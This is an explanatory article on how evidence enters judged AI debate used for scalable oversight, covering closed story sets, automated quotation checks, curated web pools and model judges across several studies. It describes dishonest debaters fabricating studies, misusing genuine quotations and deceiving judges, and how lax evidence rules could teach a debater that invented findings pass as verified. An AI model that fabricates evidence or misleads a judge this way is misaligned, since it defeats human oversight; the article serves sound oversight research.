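# Evidence in AI debate: closed document sets, citation rules and live web search

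## How a judged debate works and where evidence enters it

In AI debate, two AI systems, usually large language models, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks one of the answers. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and in most designs knows less about the question than the debaters. AI safety researchers study debate as a method of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor alone cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

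*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. Developers can train a model by having people rate its behaviour, and this works as long as the raters can see what is wrong with a bad answer. When a flaw is too subtle for them to notice, their ratings reward whatever looks right. Irving and colleagues wanted to give a second, equally capable model an incentive to find the flaw and show it to the rater.

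### The game and the claim it rests on

In the 2018 version, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Later experimenters have generally assigned the answers so that one debater always defends a false one and the experimenter can see whether the judge detects it.

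Suppose a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of the many chains of objections that bear on the question. If both debaters are strong, that chain is informative because each has picked the objection most damaging to the other's case.

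An example in the same paper shows how much debate can help a weak judge. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, which the judge cannot count. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the disputed half until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory. Under optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE (the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input), while the same judge checking a single answer reaches only the smaller class NP. They call this an analogy and do not expect practical systems to achieve it.

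All of this depends on the judge being able to check the last step. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a debate as eventually narrowing to an easily verifiable claim. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, the speaker hopes for answers that rest on something the human fully understood and require little deference to the model.

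Debate rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and later experiments have given mixed results. Irving and colleagues also set a condition that matters for evidence. When a question is too large to show the judge, the agents may reveal pieces of it, but debate works only if a revealed piece cannot be a lie. For example, agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays covered.

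Their own experiment met that condition by design. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and the judge, an image classifier, did not. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six chosen by the debaters. The dishonest agent could not fake a pixel but could choose misleading ones, and its successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The researchers suspect this happened because the agents could reveal only non-zero pixels, so an honest agent could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Quotations have a similar limitation, since no short excerpt can show that a story never mentions something.

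A variant for human players shows why a small amount of checkable evidence can be very useful. The debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, talk freely about it, and may each reveal one pixel in the whole game. Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If Bob knows the spot is not green, he can reveal it and win, so he concedes the colour if he doesn't reveal it. Alice's unproved statements about colour gain credibility because Bob could expose a false one at any moment.

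### What the judge sees

To test debate before models outstripped people, Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information hidden from the judge, so that their advantage over the judge would come from knowing more rather than thinking better. This setup is called *information asymmetry*. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used it with science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers, and what the debaters wrote. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be exact quotations, highlighted by the interface, so a full round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story. Because the stories were fiction, the judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

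The judge in such a debate works from the *transcript*, the running record of what both sides have said. In some designs the judge can interrupt with questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round, seeing only the earlier rounds, and a judge then read the result. Each debater also had a private scratchpad for planning. So the judge sees neither the debaters' planning nor any part of the source text that neither side chose to quote.

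Experimenters score a debate design by *judge accuracy*, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. With two possible answers, random guessing averages 50%. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, which is one reason so much of this research uses reading-comprehension questions and puzzles. A judge may score well for reasons unrelated to the debate, such as already knowing the answer, so accuracy means little without a comparison.

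The usual comparison is *consultancy*, introduced by Michael and colleagues. A single model argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the model. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length and quotation limits so that the judge received as much text per round as in a debate. Unlike a debater, a consultant has no informed opponent, and in their experiment with human debaters, judges were right more often when there was one. Without an opponent, only the judge, who has never read the document, can challenge a consultant who misdescribes it.

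### Two studies from 2021

In an invented example, two debaters argue about whether lower night-time speed limits on rural roads reduce collisions with deer. Debater A says they do, and cites a 2021 study of fourteen counties in which collisions fell by 31%. Debater B replies that no such study exists, and that a 2021 study that did cover those counties found no change. A answers that B has made this up. The judge has only the transcript, and so cannot check either debater's claims.

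The transcript could read the same whether both studies exist, only one does, or neither does. A judge who reasons by probabilities would multiply the prior odds on A's answer by the likelihood of this exchange if A is right, divided by its likelihood if B is right. If both debaters will produce a study whatever the facts are, that ratio is roughly one, and the judge ends where they began. Further rounds of the same kind do not help. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, a judge receives the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. A judge stuck at 50% scores −1, and another such round would lower that to −1.05, so the judge does better to stop.

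B cannot refute A's claim here because the judge has no more reason to believe B's denial than the claim itself. In the photograph game Bob could have revealed a pixel for the judge to see, but B has nothing comparable to show. An honest debater and a dishonest one can both say "that study does not exist", and the judge cannot tell from the statement which one is honest. *Self-reported evidence* is a fact, quotation or check for which the judge has only the debater's word, and it remains self-reported even when there is a second debater.

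An honest debater can try to expose an invented study by asking for its authors, method and number of collisions. The answers may contradict each other, much as a lie about one part of a photograph may clash with the parts around it. A judge who knows the field may also find the 31% figure implausible. Both checks help a little, but a fluent language model can easily invent consistent details, and debate is meant to help judges who don't know the field well enough to spot the invention themselves.

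Some judging rules make the problem worse. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models argued policy motions under instructions that ranked kinds of evidence. Specific statistics, named examples and verifiable cases with dates or numbers counted as strongest, and general examples as weak. This ranking is sound if somebody verifies the cases. If nobody does, the judge can tell that a claim is specific but not whether it is true, so an invented "2021 study" outranks an honest "as far as is known". The ranking does little harm in that study, which measured the debaters' confidence in winning, but it would reward debaters for inventing evidence in a debate meant to find the truth or to train a model.

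### Memory, a closed evidence set, or live search

Designers can leave the debaters to *argue from memory*, which requires no documents and suits almost any question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, in three turns of at most 100 words each. They gave the debaters no privileged text and relied on the model being more capable than its judges. In such a debate, the opponent and the judge can check a claim only against what they remember. An experimenter can look the claim up afterwards to help analyse the debate, but too late to affect the verdict.

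The designer can instead supply a *closed evidence set*, a collection of documents fixed before the debate, and forbid the debaters to cite anything else. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used short detective stories in this way. Two debaters with equal access to the story argued over which suspect was guilty, before a judge who had not read it. They were told not to bring in outside evidence or fabricate facts. A debater who has the same text can catch an opponent's misstatement and point to the sentence that contradicts it. The judge cannot tell from the instructions alone whether the debaters have obeyed them, but a program can check their quotations. Khan and colleagues used a tool to compare every quotation with the story and label it as verified or unverified, and they told the judge to trust only the verified ones. A verified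 quotation is similar to the pixel, because the debater chose it from the source but could not have altered it.

With *live search*, a debater queries the open web during the debate. Irving and colleagues anticipated something similar, imagining a question whose context is the whole internet and agents that reveal parts of web pages to the judge. Their condition still applies, but it is harder to meet. An opponent with its own web access can check a citation if the page is still online and unchanged. A program could save a copy of the page when it is cited and compare the quotation with that copy. The judge could also open the page, but this would take time and remove some of the information asymmetry that the experiment was set up to study. If nobody does any of this, a web address in the transcript is self-reported evidence, like A's study of the fourteen counties, even though it looks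 more credible.

### Does it exist, does it say this, is it right?

Checking a debater's source can mean checking that it exists, that it says what the debater attributes to it, or that what it says is correct. These are separate checks, and a source can pass one and fail the next. Suppose the judge in the deer case learns that A's study is real. The study may still report a 31% fall in insurance claims, which A has misreported as a fall in collisions. Even if it does report a fall in collisions, the researchers may have compared a mild winter with a harsh one, so the weather could explain the difference.

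Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran debates on disputed claims about COVID-19. Before the debates, they collected the top 15 Google results for each claim, curated them into a pool, and attached the pool to the debaters' prompts. The pool was therefore a closed set, though its contents came from the web. Because the sources came from an actual search, a citation that matches an entry in the pool points to a real page.

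The page is less certain to contain what the debater attributes to it. The search returned snippets, and Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them so that the debaters would have enough to cite. They report taking care that the expansions reflected the original content, but a sentence copied faithfully from the pool might still appear nowhere on the page. Their published prompts also have the debater itself tag the words it presents as evidence. To a judge, such a tag may look much like the label in Khan and colleagues' debates, which a program outside the debater applied after finding the words in the text.

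Rahman and colleagues included misinformation pages that endorsed the false version of each claim, to imitate what people find online. A debater on the wrong side could therefore cite a real page, report it accurately, and still be wrong. A program can check that a document exists and contains certain words, but it cannot catch this kind of error by comparing texts. Deciding whether the words support the debater's sentence takes some judgement, because an exact quotation may come from a paragraph describing a view its author goes on to reject. Whether the source is right is left to the debate, where an opponent can produce a better study or show what is wrong with this one, and the judge can weigh the two knowing at least that both exist.

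## Why experimenters give debaters a closed set of documents

Much of the research on debate between language models uses a closed set of just one short story, which the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The correct answer can be determined from the story, few judges can answer from memory, and a program can check every quotation. Both debaters start with the same material, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. Experimenters adopted this design after two studies in which judges could look at the story themselves and debate did not help them.

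### How the judge lost access to the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue either for the correct answer or for a tempting wrong one. Writers had 500 characters for each argument and could attach up to three snippets of the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of ten cents if the answer was correct and fifty cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

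The judges were 194 online workers, who could see the story for 90 seconds. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with quoted snippets for both answers, and the story with snippets and arguments. In about half of the questions, both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story had found the wrong option tempting. On these, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the snippets added. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further (71.7%).

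The writers had argued independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's flaws. A second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and snippets, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant, and the arguments still made no significant difference when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

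Michael and colleagues used the same dataset but no longer gave judges the story. Judges had unlimited time, could question the debaters, and could ask for another round. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 human debates, compared with 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates also took fewer rounds (an average of 2.7, against 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5%, against 5.8%).

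The judges' errors suggest why an opponent helped. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from the consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate could have quoted it.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. Its debates contained about a third as much new quotation per round as the human debates, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the same debate.

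Michael and colleagues think hiding the story helped make debate work, because judges who can skim a story may pay little attention to the arguments. But they also allowed more rounds, let judges ask questions, and recruited competitive debaters, whereas the earlier researchers had hired freelance writers. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Michael and colleagues also made a different comparison. Parrish and colleagues had asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the snippets, while the later study asked whether an opponent helps a judge who would otherwise hear only one side. None of its judges worked from quotations alone, so its results don't show how much the arguments helped beyond the quotations.

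### What a fixed text makes possible

To score a judge, an experimenter has to know the correct answer. This is easy to establish with a short text, because several people can read it and compare their answers. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered the same way and that most readers given 45 seconds had got wrong.

Even so, the debaters, who had studied the stories, rated the official answer arguable in 10% of cases and wrong in another 3%. The researchers estimated from this that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, a fairer standard for the 84% than 100%. They also told judges to look for the answer the question's writer had marked as correct, so a judge could do better by guessing what the writer had in mind.

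Questions about the world rarely come with a text that settles them. In the debate about deer and speed limits, a file of traffic studies could contain findings on both sides, and somebody would have to decide which were right before scoring the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, avoided this problem for GPQA, a dataset of very hard science questions, by giving the debaters an expert's explanation of the correct answer as the source text. The explanation settles the question, but the dishonest debater must then quote from a document that explains why the other side is right.

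Fiction usually keeps human judges from knowing the answers in advance. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Fiction is less reliable with model judges. The stories came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. This doesn't matter for a debater, which has the story anyway, but a model acting as judge might be able to answer from its training data. Factual texts are worse. Kenton and colleagues also used questions about Wikipedia articles, and they warn that models can probably answer many of them without the article. An experimenter can check for this by testing the judge on the questions before it sees any debate.

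A program can check a quotation only if it has the source text, and a closed set guarantees that it does. An accurate quotation can still be used to support a wrong answer, as in an example from the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues. The question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers arguing for the two answers quoted the same line, in which the machine begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters will be displeased.

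Both quotations are genuine, and the line fits either answer. The writer defending the correct answer could only add that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Judges in that experiment could check this by looking through the story. A judge who cannot see the story has to rely on the opponent to quote any mention of bounty hunters. If the opponent quotes none, that is evidence that there is none, but only if the opponent is good at searching the text.

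The number of quotations may also sway judges. When workers in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues could see the arguments as well as the snippets, each additional snippet raised the share choosing the answer it supported by 4.2 percentage points.

Giving both debaters the same text removes some of the unfairness found in courtrooms. Michael and colleagues mention prosecutors who have more money and better access to the crime scene than the defence, and lawyers who withhold evidence to surprise the other side. Two copies of one model debating over the same text have equal skill and equal access to the evidence.

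Debaters who share the same documents may still not make equal use of them. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story. The shared text also favours the honest side, because it was the basis for choosing the correct answer. On questions about the real world, the dishonest side has more to quote, such as the misinformation pages in the pool that Rahman and colleagues built.

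A fixed text also lets experimenters compare several procedures on the same question. Kenton and colleagues had a judge answer with the article, without it, after a consultancy, and after a debate, and could attribute the differences in the answers to the procedure. The fixed text also let them repeat Khan and colleagues' design with different models and additional texts, and they found the same advantage for debate over consultancy.

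Fixed documents don't make the rest of an experiment repeatable. Language models can produce different speeches from the same prompt, and participants join and leave. Michael and colleagues collected their debates over seven months, and added consultancy only in June and the GPT-4 debaters in July. They also warn that their accuracy figures are not comparable with those of Parrish and colleagues. Both studies used QuALITY, but Michael and colleagues sampled the questions differently and gave judges less access to the text.

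### Does hidden text test the right gap?

Kenton and colleagues raise the main objection to this design. The judge in these experiments is at a disadvantage because it has not read the text, and the researchers could remove that disadvantage by handing the text over. A person overseeing a far more capable AI would also be worse than it at mathematics, logic and creative thinking, and giving that person documents would not change this. Kenton and colleagues therefore argue that the gap between debaters and judge should ideally come from differences in several abilities, not only from hidden information.

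The experiment covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

When the judges could not see the article, they did better after a debate than after consultancy or on their own. The exception was Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, which did no better after a debate than on its own. But all the judges, even the weak ones, did best when they could read the article themselves instead of relying on two stronger models to argue about it. This suggests that the weak judges' main problem had been lack of access to the article.

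Without hidden text, debate still beat consultancy. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an easy comparison to win, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is harder to beat, and debate had mixed results against that baseline on the text-only tasks. It helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse after a debate than alone. Debate also made no significant difference on the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

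The researchers also read 24 of these debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. Twelve came from a logic task, and the judge's own reasoning errors caused 11 of those failures, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw. A source text would not have helped with these. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods. Six of those errors involved ambiguous questions, and only one was a dispute that no judge could have settled without verified outside information.

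Judges' accuracy in debates over hidden text may also depend little on the debating. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues did better with the verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds did not help. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate by competing against themselves, and found that judges were about as accurate after one turn as after two.

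They also tested *double consultancy*, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants do not respond to each other. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with a single consultant, 82.2% with two, and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides without replies therefore gave judges nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions, and more than half of it on the harder ones.

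The year before, Michael and colleagues had given a reason for hiding the text. Future AI systems will probably know much that their overseers do not, and an unread story is a convenient stand-in for that knowledge.

This is a good reply for knowledge that someone can point to in a passage, but Michael and colleagues are unsure how far it extends. They note that 3.5% of a story was usually enough to settle their debates, whereas an expert's intuition, or a pattern learned from very many examples, may have no short excerpt that demonstrates it. They are also unsure whether their result would carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion. The 84% is good evidence that debate can get facts from people who have them to a judge who doesn't, but it provides little evidence about whether a judge could follow an argument that is too hard for them.

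### Debates without a supplied text

Carro and colleagues relied on a gap in ability instead, and their Claude Opus 4.5 debaters argued from memory over 100 pairs of statements. The researchers wanted to know whether debate could change people's minds, so they arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate, below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not help, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

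Most of the model judges could already answer the questions correctly. The table compares the human judges' accuracy with that of the model judges when the researchers had not instructed the models to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
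| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

GPT-5.2 was the only model judge that improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, and its accuracy fell slightly more under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the clearest drop and ended slightly below chance.

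Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. A judge model that already learned the facts in training gains little from hearing them again, and it can still be talked out of a correct answer. If this is right, debate is most likely to succeed when the text is hidden from the judge. Hiding the text is therefore useful for studying how debate conveys information, but an experimenter who tests debate only this way would overestimate how well it works in general.

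The human judges' 57.6% is far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues reported, but this gap does not measure the value of a source text, because the questions, debaters and judges all differed. The correct answers in Carro and colleagues' study are also less certain, since they wrote the statements themselves and say that no domain expert verified them.

### Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

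Experimenters can also avoid hidden text by showing the judge everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. A model called the proposer offers a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. The judge's disadvantage here is its weaker ability. In one pairing, the debating model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge 12.5%.

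Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge gains little by approving everything. Compared with a proposer arguing alone, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge and had no effect in the other two.

The pairings that benefited were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of merely summarising it. In the other two pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. They also found that the critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit and that rebuttals made no measurable difference.

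A critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that input. As with a verified quote, the judge doesn't have to take the critic's word for it. Debates about code and logic puzzles can therefore be checkable without any documents, as long as the judge is able and willing to check. Elasky and colleagues think that some of the gains in hidden-text experiments came from retrieving evidence for the judge, and that judges had not become better at verification.

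In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, debaters chose their own positions on coding and reasoning tasks, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The worst case was a coding task in which both debaters had produced wrong solutions. The judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after a consultancy, apparently because the judge assumed without checking that one of two confident opponents must be correct. An experiment that assigns one debater the correct answer, as the reading-comprehension studies do, cannot reveal this problem.

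### When to use a closed set

A closed set suits a question that a limited body of text can settle, that the judge can't already answer, and whose answer can be shown in a few short passages. Examples include what a contract permits or what a witness said at a hearing. Before running any debates, a designer can have the judge answer each question twice, once with no documents and once with all of them. If the judge does well with none, what it already knows will affect the results. If it does badly with all of them, the question also tests reasoning, and a wrong verdict in a debate could come from missing evidence or poor reasoning. The best questions are those the judge answers much better with the documents than without them. Having a judge answer from the debaters' quotations alone is also worthwhile, because it helps show whether the arguments added anything.

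For mathematics, code and logic, the designer should normally show the judge the whole problem, because hiding part of it would replace the difficulty being studied with an easier one. The choice is less clear for questions about the state of the world. The designer can still limit the debate to a closed set of documents, and often should if the judge has no other way to check a source, but the judge is then deciding which answer those documents support. If the documents are wrong or out of date, a judge can decide the debate correctly and still end up with a false belief.

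High judge accuracy with a closed set of documents cannot show that debate would let judges supervise reasoning beyond their own ability. It also cannot show that debaters would find good evidence on their own, because the experimenters have already supplied it. In the story experiments, the judges had no stake in the answer and almost no prior opinion, so those results do not show how well debate would work with a judge who already believes the wrong side.

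## Building and freezing the evidence set

A designer who supplies the documents does the debaters' research for them, and can do it badly. Suppose the file on deer and speed limits contains four studies that found fewer collisions and none that found no change. A careful judge will then side with Debater A, whether or not Debater A is right, even if every quotation in the transcript is accurate.

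Working in a fixed order reduces this risk. The designer first settles the questions and their answers, then collects the documents, checks that both debaters will have something to cite, saves exact copies, and keeps a list of what they rejected. These steps are easy with a single story and much harder with a sample of the web or an archive of millions of excerpts.

### The order of work

For a question about the world, the correct answer must come from outside the document set. If the designer takes it from the same documents the debaters will use, a one-sided set produces a wrong answer key, and a judge who repeats the error is marked correct. To avoid this, the designer can use a later official count or a panel of specialists working from their own sources. For questions about a story, the designer can start with the text and write the questions from it.

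The designer then writes a rule for admitting documents before searching for them. The rule should specify the databases, search terms, languages, dates and number of results to keep. In the deer case, it might admit every study since 2000 that compares collisions before and after a change in night-time limits. Whoever applies the rule shouldn't need to consider which debater a study helps.

Next, somebody who doesn't know the correct answer tries to build the best case for each side from the set alone, and lists the passages they would quote. If one list is empty, only one debater will have quotations, and the judge may get the answer right just by favouring that debater. The science debates that Kenton and colleagues ran came close to this, since the debaters' only document explained the correct answer. A designer who finds an empty list can drop the question, look for a more tempting wrong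 answer, or look for documents that help the weaker side, though adding such documents can distort the set in another way.

To freeze an evidence set, the designer has to save the text of each document in the form the debaters will read, along with the date and the search that found it. A list of web addresses is not enough, because newspapers edit articles, scientists post new versions of their papers, and journals retract some. A *hash*, a short code computed from a file, lets other researchers confirm that they have the same text, because changing even one letter almost certainly changes the code. If the set is too large for the debaters to read in full, the designer should also save the search software and its settings, since a different ranking would show the debaters different documents.

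The list of rejected documents should give a reason for each rejection. Without such a list, a critic of the deer file can see four favourable studies but not that somebody rejected three unfavourable ones for being too small.

### One story and a strict filter

Khan and colleagues could skip most of this work because QuALITY came with stories, questions and answers, so they mainly had to decide which questions to keep. They used the dataset's hard subset, in which every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers under time pressure had. The readers with unlimited time also had to agree that the question had an unambiguous answer. The researchers kept only the most plausible of the wrong answers to each question.

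Keeping a plausible wrong answer gives the dishonest debater a case to argue. But a filter this strict removes every question on which careful readers disagree, and people overseeing an AI system will often need help with those questions. Judges are probably more accurate on the remaining questions than they would be on an unfiltered sample.

Khan and colleagues checked whether judges already knew these little-known stories by giving some judges only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, so they showed no sign of remembering the stories. A model judge given the full text was right 92.5% of the time.

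People who saw only the question and the answers were right 60% of the time, probably because something in the wording made the correct answer look more likely. Human accuracy after a debate should therefore be compared with 60%, not 50%. Each story also appeared only once in the human experiments, so that a debate about one question couldn't give away the answer to the next.

The stories were short enough for a debater to read in full, without searching. The researchers also didn't have to decide which facts about the plot to include.

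### A frozen sample of the web

Rahman and colleagues had to make many more choices to build their pools of web sources on COVID-19. Their selection instructions set six criteria for claims. The false version of a claim had to be as convincing as the true one, and people's existing beliefs had to be likely to affect their judgement. The claim had to contain checkable facts and resemble what real fact-checkers deal with. Its writing style could not reveal the answer, and it could not be vague or depend on a particular date.

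These are sensible criteria, but some of the published examples don't meet them well. One claim is that infected people who don't feel ill "may" carry as much virus as those with symptoms, and the "may" makes this hard to refute. Another is that flight has allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses, which reads more like a hypothesis than a settled fact. A judge could weigh the evidence properly on such a claim and still be marked wrong.

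For the human study, the researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with either one AI adviser (a consultancy) or two (a debate), commenting after each round, and judged the claim again. GPT-4o played all the advisers. The researchers collected 448 consultancies and 448 debates.

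Rahman and colleagues report that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Debate outperformed consultancy by 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate claims. On COVID-19, the advantage was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical ones, but the researchers' test of whether belief changed the effect of debate was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better. The judges' score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges did after debates and clearly better than they did after consultancies.

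Part of debate's lead may come from differences between the judges. All 68 judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had better and more practised judges. Randomly assigning judges to the two procedures would have removed this doubt.

The climate study applied the same method to claims from Climate-FEVER, an existing fact-checking dataset. The abstract includes climate claims in the results for human judges, but according to the appendix only language models judged them, so it is unclear how far the climate result applies to people. The set was uneven, with 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge who called everything true would have been right about 80% of the time. With a set like this, an experimenter needs to report accuracy separately for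 true and false claims, or balance them as Rahman and colleagues did for COVID-19.

The researchers also had language models judge the COVID-19 claims. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, after 70.7%. When GPT-4o imitated one of the surveyed people, using that person's background and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% if the debaters were also told whom it was imitating.

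### Evidence written by a model and tagged by a debater

GPT-4o also wrote part of the evidence in these pools by lengthening the search snippets. The researchers call this step both expansion and summarisation, but only summarisation requires the full page. A model that expands a snippet without the page has to add material from memory or make it up, and the result is then stored in the pool under a real web address.

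The opponent may not detect the alteration, because it is another copy of GPT-4o and a sentence generated by one copy may seem plausible to another. In a debate over a story, the opponent can check the original. Here, both debaters use the same pool, which contains the altered text but not the original.

A designer can keep a model from adding material to the evidence by saving each whole page and having a program cut excerpts from it. If the pages are so long that summaries are necessary, the designer should label each summary as machine-written and keep the original next to it. To test an existing pool, the designer can draw fifty entries at random and look for each statement on the saved page. The share of statements that can't be found there estimates how much the model added.

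The evidence tags are also hard to check automatically. In one version of the prompts, Rahman and colleagues told debaters to make each point in their own words, mark a key phrase of five to ten words as evidence, and put the source's address after it. In the sample sentence, the marked phrase is the statement that dolphins sleep with one half of the brain at a time. Because the marked words are the debater's paraphrase, a program could not confirm them by searching the pool for the same words.

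The judges who imitated people were told to treat evidence as verified if it had both a tag and an address. A debater can meet this standard by typing both, even if the source doesn't support the phrase. The rule has no outside check like the one in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran. Debaters were also told in their prompts that winning came before absolute honesty.

The debaters may have represented their sources faithfully, and the judges reached 70% accuracy. But a debater trained under these rules could learn that an invented finding counts as verified if it appears beside a real web address. The rule also complicates the comparison between model judges, because the prompt for judges without an assigned background did not include it. Some of the gain from 69.8% to 78.5% could come from the different instructions on evidence.

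### An archive that debaters built

A designer can also reuse an existing collection. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) did this in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* for American policy debate, a school and college competition in which one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. Their system, DeepDebater, draws on OpenDebateEvidence, an archive of more than three million "cards" that students used in tournaments. Each card contains a quoted passage, often several pages long, from a published source, with the key words highlighted. Each card also has a full citation and a "tag", a short statement of what the passage is supposed to prove.

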